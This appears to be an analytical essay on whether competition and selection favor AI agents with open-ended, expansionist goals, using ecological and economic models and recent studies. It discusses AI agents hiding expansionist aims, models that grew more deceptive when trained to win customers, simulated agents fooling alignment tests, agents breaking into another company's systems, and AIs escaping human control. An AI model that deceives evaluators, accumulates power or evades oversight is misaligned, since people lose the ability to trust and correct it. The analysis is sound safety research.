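The groups stop changing when both growth rates are zero, so S + 0.5E = 100 and E + 0.5S = 150. The solution is about 33 for the satiable agents and 133 for the expansionists. Each group can also grow from almost nothing when the other is established. For example, when expansionists hold 150 and satiable agents hold almost nothing, the satiable group grows at a quarter of its maximum rate.

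The growth rates r_S and r_E don't affect where the groups settle. If expansionists could grow ten times as fast, they would reach 133 sooner and stop there. In the earlier compounding formula, any lasting advantage in growth eventually gave expansionists almost everything, because nothing slowed them down as they got bigger. Here both groups run out of room, so where they settle depends on how much room each has and how much of it the other takes.

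If each unit held by expansionists takes up 0.8 units of the satiable agents' room instead of 0.5, expansionists holding 150 units fill 120 units of a space that holds only 100. The satiable group then shrinks whatever its size and eventually disappears. The threshold between coexistence and disappearance is two-thirds of a unit, the ratio of the two capacities (100 to 150).

The decline can be slow. If r_S is 10% a year, the satiable group eventually shrinks by about 2% a year and takes about 35 years to halve. An observer could see both types in business for decades and wrongly conclude that they can coexist. Clark and colleagues call this a transient state, as distinct from a steady state in which every species persists.

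### Niche and competitive strength

The satiable agents disappeared in the second case, but the equations don't show directly whether they were too weak or too similar to their competitors. The ecologist Peter Chesson developed a theory that separates the two. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, give its formulas for two species. If c is the expansionists' effect on the satiable agents and d is the effect in the other direction, the formulas become:

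niche overlap = √(c × d)

strength ratio = (100/150) × √(d/c)

An overlap of 0 means that at least one group has no effect on the other, and 1 means that, on average, they crowd each other as much as they crowd themselves. The strength ratio is the satiable agents' overall competitive strength divided by the expansionists'. The satiable agents survive if this ratio is greater than the overlap, and the expansionists survive if it is less than 1 divided by the overlap. So to survive, a group must be more than half as strong as its competitor when the overlap is 0.5, and more than 90% as strong when it is 0.9.

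The table keeps d at 0.5 and varies c.

| Expansionists' effect on satiable agents | Niche overlap | Strength ratio | Satiable agents settle at | Expansionists settle at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 71 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 33 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 14 | 143 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0 | 150 |

For example, in one experiment, two species that use different parts of the underwater light spectrum were almost equally good at competing for phosphorus. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* suggests that the difference in light use may have helped stabilize their coexistence. The species were much less equal in competing for nitrogen, and in that case the difference in light use was not enough to stabilize coexistence.

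In the table, a single change made the satiable agents both weaker and more similar to their competitors. Song and colleagues model the underlying resources and find that strength and similarity almost always change together, and that a change which seems to help coexistence can end up harming it. For instance, a rule that reserved some work for satiable agents would reduce their overlap with competitors. But if complying were expensive, the rule would also weaken them and could leave them worse off than before.

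The theory also has limits that matter for AI. *Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) explains that Chesson's methods assume small fluctuations around conditions that stay the same in the long run. An economy that AI is transforming would not meet that assumption. The test of whether each type can grow when rare can also fail when there are many types. Suppose a satiable agent does well when it enters a market with two expansionist firms, but it takes so many customers from the weaker firm that the firm closes. If that firm was all that kept the stronger one from cutting its prices, the stronger firm may then cut them and drive out the satiable agent too.

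### Sharing one scarce input

The Lotka–Volterra equations don't explain where numbers such as 0.5 and 0.8 come from. For this reason, Tilman (1980), in *Resources*, called the equations "more descriptive than predictive" and built models that specify what each species consumes. His best-known rule is that when species depend on a single scarce resource, the one that can survive on the least of it drives out the others (*A microbiologist's field guide to community ecology*).

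Suppose one kind of alga needs 2 units of phosphate per liter to maintain its numbers, and another needs 3. At 5 units per liter, both multiply and use up phosphate. When the level falls to 3, the second stops increasing. The first keeps multiplying until the level reaches 2, which is too low for the second to maintain its numbers.

*Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a review in which about 75% of tests agreed with Tilman's predictions, but adds that researchers know much less about how well the predictions hold in natural communities where conditions vary.

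Computing power could be such a resource for AI agents. In a market, the agent that can survive on the least is the one that can stay in business at the highest price. Suppose two agents do the same work and earn $3 from each hour of computing. The satiable agent's owner wants at least 50 cents of profit an hour to spend, and will shut it down if computing costs more than $2.50. The expansionist's owner takes nothing out. If expansionists keep reinvesting their profits in renting more computers, they will push the price past $2.50 and the satiable agent will close. Becker's most patient household ended up with all the capital in much the same way, because it kept saving at a return the others thought too low.

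But efficiency matters as much as ambition under this rule. If the satiable agent needed less computing for each job and earned $3.60 an hour, it could pay $3.10 for computing and still give its owner 50 cents. Expansionists would stop growing when the price reached $3, so the satiable agent would stay in business. It might not drive them out, however, because it stops buying computing once it has enough. A more efficient expansionist would keep buying and take the whole market if nothing else stopped it.

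People could in principle use this rule against expansionists. Tilman (1999) suggested that when many species compete for the same single resource, introducing a desirable competitor might be enough to control a pest, though he described such methods as untested. For AI, this would mean continuing to deploy copies of a modest agent that does the expansionist's job with less computing. The copies would have to multiply until computing became too expensive for the expansionist, so somebody would have to want that growth even though the agents themselves did not.

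More types of agents can survive when more than one input is scarce. The mathematician Simon Levin showed that, in a large class of models, the number of species that coexist at a steady state cannot exceed the number of factors limiting their growth. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (Cui, Marsland and Mehta, 2024) adds that for two species to coexist on two resources, each must make relatively more use of the resource that matters more to its own growth. Suppose a shortage of human nurses limits how many home-care agents can operate, while a shortage of computing limits trading agents. If home-care agents mostly use nurses and trading agents mostly use computing, each group's growth slows its own further growth more than it slows the other group's.

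### What could count as a niche for an AI agent

Clark and colleagues note that Levin's limiting factors can include predators or differences between places and times, not just materials, as long as each has its own effect on growth. The demand for a particular kind of work could therefore count as a limiting factor for AI agents, even if every agent runs on the same computers.

Some satiable agents might survive through specialized knowledge, such as how to maintain one manufacturer's dialysis machines. Others might serve local markets too small to interest an expansionist. *Toward a Theory of Coexistence in Shared Social-Ecological Systems*, which applies ecological theory to salmon fisheries in Cook Inlet, Alaska, notes that direct competitors often coexist by using different parts of an area or using it at different times. It adds that a distinct niche is necessary but not sufficient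 for coexistence, because the niche a species occupies now may differ from the conditions in which it could survive.

Satiable agents may have a more secure niche in roles that require trust. A company that hires an AI agent to audit its accounts will show it prices, suppliers and plans, and does not want the agent to use them to start a rival business. A satiable agent that wants only to do the audit therefore has an advantage. Some customers might pay more for restraint in other work too. A hospital, for example, could prefer a purchasing agent that never buys more than it was asked to. But satiable agents keep this advantage only if customers can distinguish them from expansionists that behave modestly until they have won enough contracts.

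General-purpose models remove niches based on skill. If one model can maintain dialysis machines, prepare tax returns and manage a warehouse, an expansionist agent can enter a new trade by changing a prompt. Harpole (2016) reports a similar effect in plants. At 45 grassland sites, plant diversity fell as experimenters added more of the nutrients that had limited growth. In poor soil, a plant that is bad at getting nitrogen can survive by being good at getting phosphorus. In rich soil, that advantage no longer helps, and plants compete mainly for light. If every agent has the same skills, competition may likewise depend on who can pay the most for computing.

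Even so, the niches don't have to be completely separate. In the example with capacities of 100 and 150, satiable agents survive as long as each expansionist takes less than two-thirds as much of their room as another satiable agent would. An auditing agent could lose much of its routine work to expansionists and stay in business on the rest.

### Trade and property

In an economy with property rights, an expansionist agent that wants a hospital's land or fuel has to buy it, and the hospital can refuse, whereas a tall plant takes light from its neighbors without paying them. Expansionist and satiable agents can also gain from each other. As expansionists get richer, they may buy more from satiable agents, and their effect on the satiable group in the Lotka–Volterra equations could then be positive instead of negative.

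The economist David Ricardo's principle of *comparative advantage* explains why trade can benefit a party that is worse at everything. Suppose that in an hour an expansionist agent can write 20 contracts or make 10 translations, while a satiable agent can write 2 contracts or make 4 translations. The expansionist gives up two contracts for each translation it makes, while the satiable agent gives up only half a contract. Both therefore gain if the satiable agent translates and the expansionist trades it one contract for each translation. The satiable agent then gets 4 contracts for an hour's work instead of 2.

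The principle of comparative advantage guarantees that both agents can gain from some trade, but not that the weaker one can cover its costs. The expansionist will never pay more than 2 contracts for a translation, so an hour of the satiable agent's work is worth at most 8 contracts. If both agents run on the same kind of computer, the expansionist can earn 20 contracts from an hour on it, so it will pay more for that hour than the satiable agent can earn. The satiable agent then can't afford to run, even though it still has a comparative advantage in translation.

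If the satiable agent's owner also owned the computer, the owner could rent it to the expansionist for almost 20 contracts an hour and buy more translations than the satiable agent could have made. The expansionist's success would make the owner richer, although the satiable agent might no longer have a job. Owning scarce inputs protects a party with modest goals much better than being able to sell its work, as long as others respect its ownership.

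### Whether satiable agents need power to defend themselves

The argument's second conclusion is that satiable agents must seek power to protect themselves, because others might not respect their property. This applies to some satiable agents much more than others. An agent that books a flight and then shuts down has nothing to defend, whereas one that manages a hospital's fuel for twenty years does, unless the hospital would replace whatever it lost.

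A simple calculation shows how much defense such an agent would need. Suppose it holds $10 million of property, and an attacker must spend k dollars to overcome each dollar of its defenses. A successful attacker takes the property and the defenses too. If the agent spends D on defense, an attack costs k × D and gains $10 million + D, so it stops being profitable when:

D = $10 million / (k − 1)

| Attacker's cost per dollar of defense (k) | Defense needed |
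|---|---|
| $5 | $2.5 million |
| $2 | $10 million |
| $1.10 | $100 million |
| $1 or less | no amount is enough |

The attacker's wealth does not appear in the formula, so a satiable agent doesn't have to keep up with the largest expansionist. It only has to make robbing it unprofitable. When defense is cheap, the agent wants $12.5 million instead of $10 million but remains satiable. When attackers have the advantage, every additional dollar of defense attracts more attacks than it deters, and the agent has the same reason to keep accumulating as one with an open-ended goal.

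The calculation covers only attackers seeking a profit from a single target. An expansionist might accept a loss to remove a competitor or gain control of a vital port. It might also use its wealth to develop better weapons, which would lower k. Copies of one AI model can also share the same weaknesses. Suppose a thousand identical agents each hold $10 million and spend $2.5 million on defense. If k is 5, finding a way past one agent's defenses costs $12.5 million, but if the same method works on all of them, it brings in up to $10 billion.

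Satiable agents could also arm themselves against each other. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*: what one party does to feel safer makes others feel less safe, even if nobody wants to attack. For example, a hospital's agent might buy software that can disable an intruder's computers. A water company's agent can't be sure that the hospital will use it only for defense, so it buys some too. If each wants $2 million of defenses plus half of whatever the other has, both stop at $4 million. If each wants 110% of what the other has instead of half, still on top of the $2 million, they never stop buying, even if neither faces an expansionist.

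Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued that the security dilemma is mildest when defense has the advantage over attack and when others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Backup copies, thicker walls and spare fuel don't threaten others with attack, though a large enough stockpile of fuel could leave an agent's neighbors short. A satiable agent that can protect itself with these measures does not need power over others. Tarsney's "easy to please" agent wanted power mainly to avoid a few bad outcomes, and it may be able to avoid them while gaining very little power over anyone else.

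### A shared protector

Hospitals don't keep armies, because they can call the police. A shared protector can also be far cheaper than separate defenses. A thousand agents that each need $2.5 million of defenses would spend $2.5 billion separately. If attackers can strike only one agent at a time, and a single force can reach any agent quickly enough, $2.5 million could protect them all, or $2,500 each. If attackers can strike a hundred at once, the cost is $250,000 each, a tenth of what each would spend alone.

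A protector removes the need for satiable agents to seek power individually, but it must be strong enough to stop the strongest attacker, and the agents must trust it to respond. Otherwise they have reason to keep their own weapons. They also need protection from the protector, which could take their property more easily than most expansionists could. A human government with courts and elections could fill the role, and other firms might help by policing attackers.

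The protector's strength also has to keep up with the expansionists'. In the earlier example, where satiable agents stop growing at $99 million, expansionists own about $9 billion after 50 years. A 1% tax on the satiable agents alone would raise about $1 million a year. A 1% tax on everybody would raise about $92 million a year, but nearly all of it would come from the expansionists, who could use their share of the budget to influence whom the protector protects.

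## People who build and buy AI agents as the selecting force

A protector can act only once an expansionist exists, but developers and customers decide before then which agents to build, copy and pay for. If enough of them preferred modest agents, they could cancel an expansionist's advantage before it compounded, and premise 4 would fail.

### The argument from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) argue that human choices make selfish AI much less likely than Hendrycks thinks. They regard his three conditions for selection as a bare minimum, because evolution that meets them can still be Darwinian to different degrees.

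A framework borrowed from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith compares evolving populations on several scales, including how faithful the copying is and whether small changes in design make small differences to success. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, since some spread faster than others but they do not mutate. Empires are also marginal, because successful ones grow without having clear offspring.

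AI development also differs from typical cases of natural selection. Engineers borrow ideas from unrelated systems, so designs don't have clear lines of descent, and they sometimes replace a design wholesale instead of adjusting it. Most important, they have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Boudry and Friederich argue that blind selection is what tends to produce selfishness, so this foresight weakens the reason to expect selfishness in AI.

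In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) illustrates the point with dogs. Dogs vary, inherit their traits, and differ in how many offspring they leave, so all three conditions hold. But breeders kill dogs that attack people, or at least stop them from breeding, and most dogs are friendly as a result. Boudry considers an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and he counts house cats as only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. By this test AI is still domesticated, because people decide which models to develop and release, and developers hurry to retrain chatbots that behave dangerously.

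Boudry then argues that competition between ruthless companies need not produce ruthless products, because customers decide which products succeed. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, since an airline that neglects safety risks its reputation. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, mainly because the public feared radiation. He adds that even hostile governments have no use for weapons that turn on their makers.

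Boudry and Friederich concede to Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive. Boudry writes that Hendrycks's paper made him take evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich came to worry less about evolution but still worries about other routes to disaster. Their paper sets aside instrumental pressure, so it does not address agents that gather resources as a means to a goal somebody gave them.

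### Docile agents can still expand

The domestication argument is a good reply to the claim that competition will breed agents that defy their owners. It is a weaker reply to premise 4, because an agent that reinvests every dollar on its owner's orders is still docile. Boudry notes that people bred pit bulls and Rottweilers to be aggressive toward other animals but not toward their owners. Someone who wants a company to grow might want an agent that is similarly aggressive toward others but not toward its owner.

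Boudry's examples from industry also depend on who suffers the harm. A passenger who chooses a careless airline may die in a crash, so passengers have a strong reason to choose carefully. But a carelessly run nuclear plant endangers its neighbors whether or not they buy its electricity, and in his account public fear and very strict regulation made the plants safe. An agent that ruins its competitors or drives up the price of a hospital's diesel may not harm its own customers, who may even pay less.

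Unlike dogs, AI agents can also earn money. A profitable agent can pay for more computing as long as its owner leaves it running. Customers still affect how fast it grows, because they determine what it earns.

The two companies described earlier earned the same return, but the expansionist one grew at 20% by reinvesting all its profit, while the other grew at 10% by reinvesting half. To cancel this advantage, customers would have to halve the expansionist's profit. If it charges $110 for a service that costs $100 to provide, they could do this by refusing to pay more than $105, a discount of less than 5%. But if the service cost only $40 to provide, they would have to insist on a discount of $35. So a mild preference for modest companies could be enough in a business with thin margins, if nearly all customers shared it and knew which companies were expansionist.

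### Boudry's exchange with his critics

In their 2026 paper on evolvable AI, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry called the comparison with domestic animals false reassurance. They argue that breeders selected animals for traits like fur color or the taste of their milk, which don't affect whether people can control them, while developers select AI for intelligence, and human control depends on our being more intelligent. Boudry quotes these objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate doesn't come with intelligence; either somebody has to program it or blind selection has to produce it over thousands of generations.

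Chess programs are rather easy cases because they can only choose chess moves. The two sides also discuss a more relevant system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version. Müller and colleagues see such methods as moving toward an ecosystem in which nobody sets the standard of success. Boudry points out that people wrote the coding tests, and that an agent's results on them largely determine whether it has descendants.

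Another objection is that many people do the selecting. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users, hobbyists and competitors can all easily copy and change it, which Müller and colleagues think looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He thinks having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AIs will become the same type.

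Boudry's critics also argue that later users can undo what a careful developer did. A platform may choose whatever holds people's attention, an attacker may choose whatever attacks best, and a market may reward the company that releases its product first. Boudry accepts that this can do harm, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. But he attributes the harm to people who want profit, not to blind evolution.

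That is a fair point about what to call the process, but it doesn't cast doubt on premise 4, because the argument already allows for people who deliberately choose growth. Having many breeders also makes premise 1 more likely. Dog breeds can stay diverse partly because a terrier's owner can keep feeding it however many Great Danes there are, whereas agents that bid against each other for computing can be outbid.

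Boudry's critics later argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by what they do. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders did this for thousands of years without knowing genetics. It worked for dogs partly because aggressive dogs usually show their aggression early. An AI agent that hides its expansionist ambitions would be much harder to breed out.

Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports his critics' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He thinks some AIs will probably escape human control eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

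### Cowen's demand for a model

Much of this dispute is about which analogy fits best. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked for a formal model instead. In his 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he wondered why Hendrycks drew such extreme conclusions without one, when evolutionary biology and economics have so many. He named two things that any model should include.

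One argument is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. If so, the outcome depends on how much ruthlessness people want in the agents that work for them. Cowen does not look for ruthlessness in his own employees and research assistants, but he allowed that other people might. He said the answer depends on the context and mentioned finance bots as a possible worry.

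People can also write contracts with AI agents, as employers do with workers they cannot watch all day. Cowen notes that if an agent is indifferent to risk, its principal may be able to get the best possible result from it. The textbook method is to charge the agent a fixed fee and let it keep whatever else it earns, so that it bears the full cost of its mistakes. This may keep the agent from shirking, but it is a poor way to limit the agent's growth, because the agent keeps the profits.

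### Lo and Zhao's model

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) present a model in which people favor the AIs that help them. The AIs are lineages of instances that share weights and infrastructure. In each round of training and deployment, an *aligned* instance uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to humans and the rest to make copies of itself. A *self-directed* instance uses all of its resources to make copies. Neither ever reaches a point where it has enough. If c is 0.05, they differ only in that the aligned instance puts 95% of its resources into copies and the self-directed one puts in 100%.

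Each round also carries a probability p of a shock to the whole lineage, such as a flaw in the shared weights or a failure of the energy supply. After a shock, an instance leaves copies only if it is restored. Humans try to restore the aligned instances with accuracy s, meaning they restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. A lineage may also be able to restore some of its own instances. Let a be the lineage's capacity to restore instances and h the human capacity.

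Selection then favors the lineage in which the following share of instances is aligned:

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

The share is zero if the result is negative and 1 if the result is above 1. The formula requires s to be greater than 1/2 and assumes that humans offer restoration but no other reward.

The first term, p/c, is easiest to see when humans make no mistakes and the lineage cannot restore itself. If a share f of the lineage is aligned, a normal round multiplies its size by an amount proportional to 1 − cf, because service uses up resources. A shock multiplies it by an amount proportional to f, because only aligned instances come back. Apart from a constant, the lineage's logarithmic growth per round is therefore

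p × ln(f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − cf)

This is greatest when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which gives f = p/c. The calculation has the same form as the Kelly rule, and service to humans corresponds to insurance.

If p = 0.02 and c = 0.05, shocks come about once in 50 rounds and p/c is 40%. A wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest in normal rounds but dies out at the first shock. A wholly aligned lineage survives the shock intact but loses the full 5% every round. After 50 rounds with one shock, a lineage that is 40% aligned is about 84% larger than the wholly aligned one, even though humans restore less than half of it after the shock.

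Lo and Zhao call the second term *leakage*. Humans restore some self-directed instances by mistake, and these get the insurance without giving up anything for it. With s = 0.9, leakage is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 12 percentage points, so the favored share falls from 40% to about 28%. The third term is *substitution*, which arises because a lineage that can repair itself needs human help less. If its capacity for repair is a fifth of the human capacity, substitution lowers the share by another 24.5 points, to about 3%.

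| Accuracy of human restoration (s) | Aligned share if the lineage cannot restore itself | Aligned share if its own capacity is a fifth of the human one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 28% | 3% |
| 80% | 7% | 0% |

With these values of p and c, selection favors no aligned behavior once accuracy falls below about 78%, even in a lineage that depends entirely on humans.

### Why gratitude in general is not enough

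If humans restore instances at random (s = 1/2), the favored share is zero whatever the other numbers are. This holds even if aligned instances make humanity much richer and humans spend the extra wealth on AI, because all lineages share the benefit while only the aligned ones give up growth to produce it. At c = 0.05, a wholly aligned lineage would shrink by half relative to a self-directed one about every 14 rounds. The favored share can be above zero only if humans direct their help toward the lineages that produced the benefit.

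Payment in normal times can favor aligned agents far more than rescue after a disaster does. Suppose humans also give an instance a reward worth a fraction B of its normal output, and direct it with the same accuracy. An aligned instance then receives, on average, (2s − 1) × B more than a self-directed one. Lo and Zhao show that if this difference is at least c, selection favors lineages that are entirely aligned. With s = 0.9 and c = 0.05, a reward of 6.25% of normal output is enough. This is the paper's most encouraging result for customers, because they commonly pay a little more for a supplier they trust.

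The incentive can also disappear as AI develops. If a lineage recovers more by spending resources on backup systems than by spending them on serving humans, selection favors dropping the service altogether. Population growth alone can have the same effect if total human capacity for repairs is fixed, because each instance's share shrinks. In the example with 90% accuracy, aligned behavior disappears when the lineage's own repair capacity exceeds about 23% of the human capacity available per instance. A lineage that starts at 10% would pass that point once the AI population had grown about 2.3-fold.

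### Who pays for careful evaluation?

Telling aligned instances from self-directed ones takes time and money. If one hospital studies an agent carefully and rejects it, the rejection puts pressure on developers, which benefits every other hospital, including those that checked nothing. Careful evaluation is therefore a *public good*, something people can benefit from without contributing to.

Lo and Zhao model this with two types of people. Careful people pay for evaluation, while the others restore instances at random. If both types benefit equally from aligned AI, the careful ones are always worse off by the cost of evaluation, so their share of the population falls toward zero. Average accuracy also falls, until selection no longer favors aligned behavior.

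The decline can also begin when careful people do get some private benefit. In the running example, if careful people are 90% accurate, they must make up more than about 69% of the population before selection favors any aligned behavior. Below that level, they get no benefit from being careful. Above it, the benefit must still exceed what they lose by being careful. The same society could therefore end up with everyone careful or no one careful, depending on how many people were careful at the start and how quickly AI became important to them. Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as an inherited trait that spreads over human generations. A company could abandon it much faster by cutting its purchasing department's evaluation budget.

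Humans can also penalize instances they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao find that this can favor real compliance, but when evaluation is imperfect, heavy penalties can instead favor agents that only appear to comply. Alignment that depends on penalties also may not last after they end. If humans no longer favored aligned instances in any way, a 5% fitness disadvantage per AI generation would reduce their numbers relative to self-directed ones by about 92% within one human generation, assuming 50 AI generations per human generation.

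### Limits of the model

The 28% depends heavily on the assumption that instances of a lineage choose independently, some serving humans while others copy themselves. Lo and Zhao also work out the case in which all instances make the same choice in each round. The lineage can then no longer hedge, and selection favors either complete alignment or none. With the running example's numbers, selection favors no alignment, even if the lineage cannot restore itself. Copies of one model with similar instructions may well be closer to this case.

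Slow selection is another difficulty. The formula gives the share that selection eventually favors, but in three simulated cases the population took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to that share after human control ended. At two generations a year, that would be 300 to 1,100 years. The behavior people see soon after they loosen control could be quite different from what selection will sustain.

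Nobody knows realistic values for most of the parameters. Lo and Zhao point out, for example, that there is no record of the shocks they describe from which to estimate p. They tried 400,000 combinations of values from ranges chosen for illustration, and counted how often selection favored enough alignment to keep the human population in their model from declining. It did so in 2.4% of combinations with restoration alone, and in 36.4% when humans also paid a reward worth 20% of normal output. They warn that these percentages are not real-world probabilities, but the comparison again suggests that regular payment matters more than rescue.

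The model also describes how AI systems behave but not what their goals are, and its AI systems do not plan, bargain or try to influence the people who judge them. It leaves out the companies through which most people get AI. It only partly meets Cowen's demand, because it includes people who favor the AIs that help them but does not include contracts.

### What happens when customers reward results

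In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study a conflict that buyers create when they want an agent both to finish its task and to follow a rule. In one of their examples, someone asks an assistant to share a document. Sending it completes the task, but the rule may require the assistant to withhold it.

Their model builds on Brennan and Lo's earlier one, in which animals that all faced the same conditions did best as a group by dividing themselves between two actions. Suppose the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of rounds and following the rule in the other 20%, and each round rewards the same action for every copy of the agent. The fastest-growing lineage then completes the task 80% of the time and follows the rule the other 20%, although its copies succeed only 68% of the time on average.

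In a test environment that scores only completed tasks, the agent that always completes the task wins, so its success there is little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Brennan and colleagues open with the example of a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which agents broke into another company's systems.

Giving an agent a rule as a second objective alongside its task does not necessarily help. If a designer gives the two fixed weights, a large enough gain on the task will outweigh the rule. For example, an assistant will almost certainly share a document it should never share if the request is urgent enough. An agent that learns how often people reward each action in each situation does better, because it can learn that some requests never justify breaking the rule. But it learns whatever its environment rewards, and later training that scores only tasks can gradually undo that learning.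 Where one violation could end a deployment, Brennan and colleagues find a case for forbidding the action outright, although a mistaken prohibition can also do harm.

As with the animals, dividing the copies this way no longer helps if their risks are independent. When each customer judges only its own copy, a lineage that always completes the task grows about 18% faster per round than one that divides its copies 80 to 20, and is five times as large after ten rounds. Ordinary purchasing often works this way. A thousand separate customers who each care about the rule a fifth of the time could end up with agents that never follow it. If all the customers heard about a violation and left together, the whole lineage would suffer, and selection would favor following the rule some of the time.

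### When buyers want restraint and when they want growth

Buyers select against expansion most reliably when they pay for it and can see it. A hospital that uses a purchasing agent pays for every unnecessary barrel of diesel, gets a bill each month and can cancel the contract. The hospital can judge the agent by its orders without knowing whether it has an open-ended goal.

Investors, by contrast, want growth. Someone who puts savings into an AI-run fund will move the money elsewhere if the fund stops growing at a modest size. Better evaluation would strengthen this selection by helping investors find the agents that grow fastest. The same pressure applies to Cowen's finance bots and to any other agent whose owner keeps the profits.

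Most customers are probably somewhere in between. A person who orders a parcel wants it to arrive cheaply and on time, and has no opinion about whether the delivery company reinvests its profits. In Lo and Zhao's model, this indifference is enough for self-directed agents to win, because only the aligned ones bear a cost. Buyers who do care can make up for the others' indifference by paying a premium for restraint, but the fewer they are, the more each has to pay. In the running example, the premium has to be 6.25% if every customer pays it, 12.5% if half do, and 62.5% if only one in ten does.

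## Experiments with competing AI agents

A direct test of the argument would put agents with open-ended goals in the same market as agents with capped goals, give the winners more resources or more copies, and measure how the share of each type changed. No published study appears to have done this, but researchers have run parts of such a test in experiments where AI agents compete for customers, money or survival.

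### Training a model to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a model read a real description of an electronics product and wrote competing pitches for it. GPT-4o-mini played twenty shoppers with different personalities, who explained what they thought of the pitches and picked one. The researchers then trained the model on the pitches that most shoppers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the shoppers' comments. The other two tasks worked the same way, with candidates' biographies and news articles instead of product descriptions.

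Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new material, so a 50% win rate would mean training had made no difference. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content. The table shows some of the results for text feedback.

| Model and task | Contests won after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
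| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior. Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and behavior, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

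The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which sound larger than the changes in the table. The 188.6% rise in disinformation, for example, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different versions of Llama's training. The version that gained 6.3 points in sales raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

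Deception can explain only a small part of Llama's success in sales, unless GPT-4o failed to detect most of it. Training raised the share of misleading pitches by about 0.3 percentage points, so even if each additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, deception would account for only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. On social media, Llama won more often while making fewer false claims. The experiment is good evidence that training a model to please an audience can make it less honest, but much weaker evidence that it wins because of the dishonesty.

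This experiment also studied training within one model. The pitches competed, and training changed the model's weights to favor the kind that won. No agent gained money or copies while another lost them. Selection between agents would begin if businesses saw that the trained model sold more and switched to it.

### Selecting agents by their test scores

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates selection between agents without using language models. Each agent is a collection of abstract "beliefs". A belief has one number for how much it raises the agent's score on an alignment test and another for how much good or harm it does in the world. A deceptive belief raises the score but does harm. Agents with higher scores leave more copies on average.

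Eicher ran each setting 50 times. When test scores had no connection with real value, the share of deceptive beliefs in the population rose from about 25% to about 35%. When scores matched real value perfectly, the share ended at zero. Stronger selection brought the population to its final state sooner but made little difference to the final share of deceptive beliefs.

In a more complicated version, the beliefs came from benign, neutral and deceptive groups. When 10% came from the deceptive group, about 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. This overstates the rise, because the 32% includes some beliefs from the other two groups that also score well and do harm, while the 10% leaves them out.

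When the evaluators steadily got better at recognizing harmful beliefs, the deceptive share fell by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, with no significant loss of score, when the simulation also let beliefs mutate and let the evaluators add questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs.

These results agree with Harris's point that selection can reward the ability to fool evaluators as well as real ability. They are relevant to premise 4 because customers who want modest agents must be able to recognize them. The experiments don't test whether expansionists grow faster, since the simulated agents have no resources to reinvest.

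### Vending machines in competition

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has produced the longest series of experiments in which agents compete for money. In its Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes difficulties such as dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. A model's score is its final balance, averaged over five runs.

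Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged just over $8,000. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents that figure as the result of a competition, but TechFeed attributes it to the test in which the model runs its business alone. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, far more than either model averaged.

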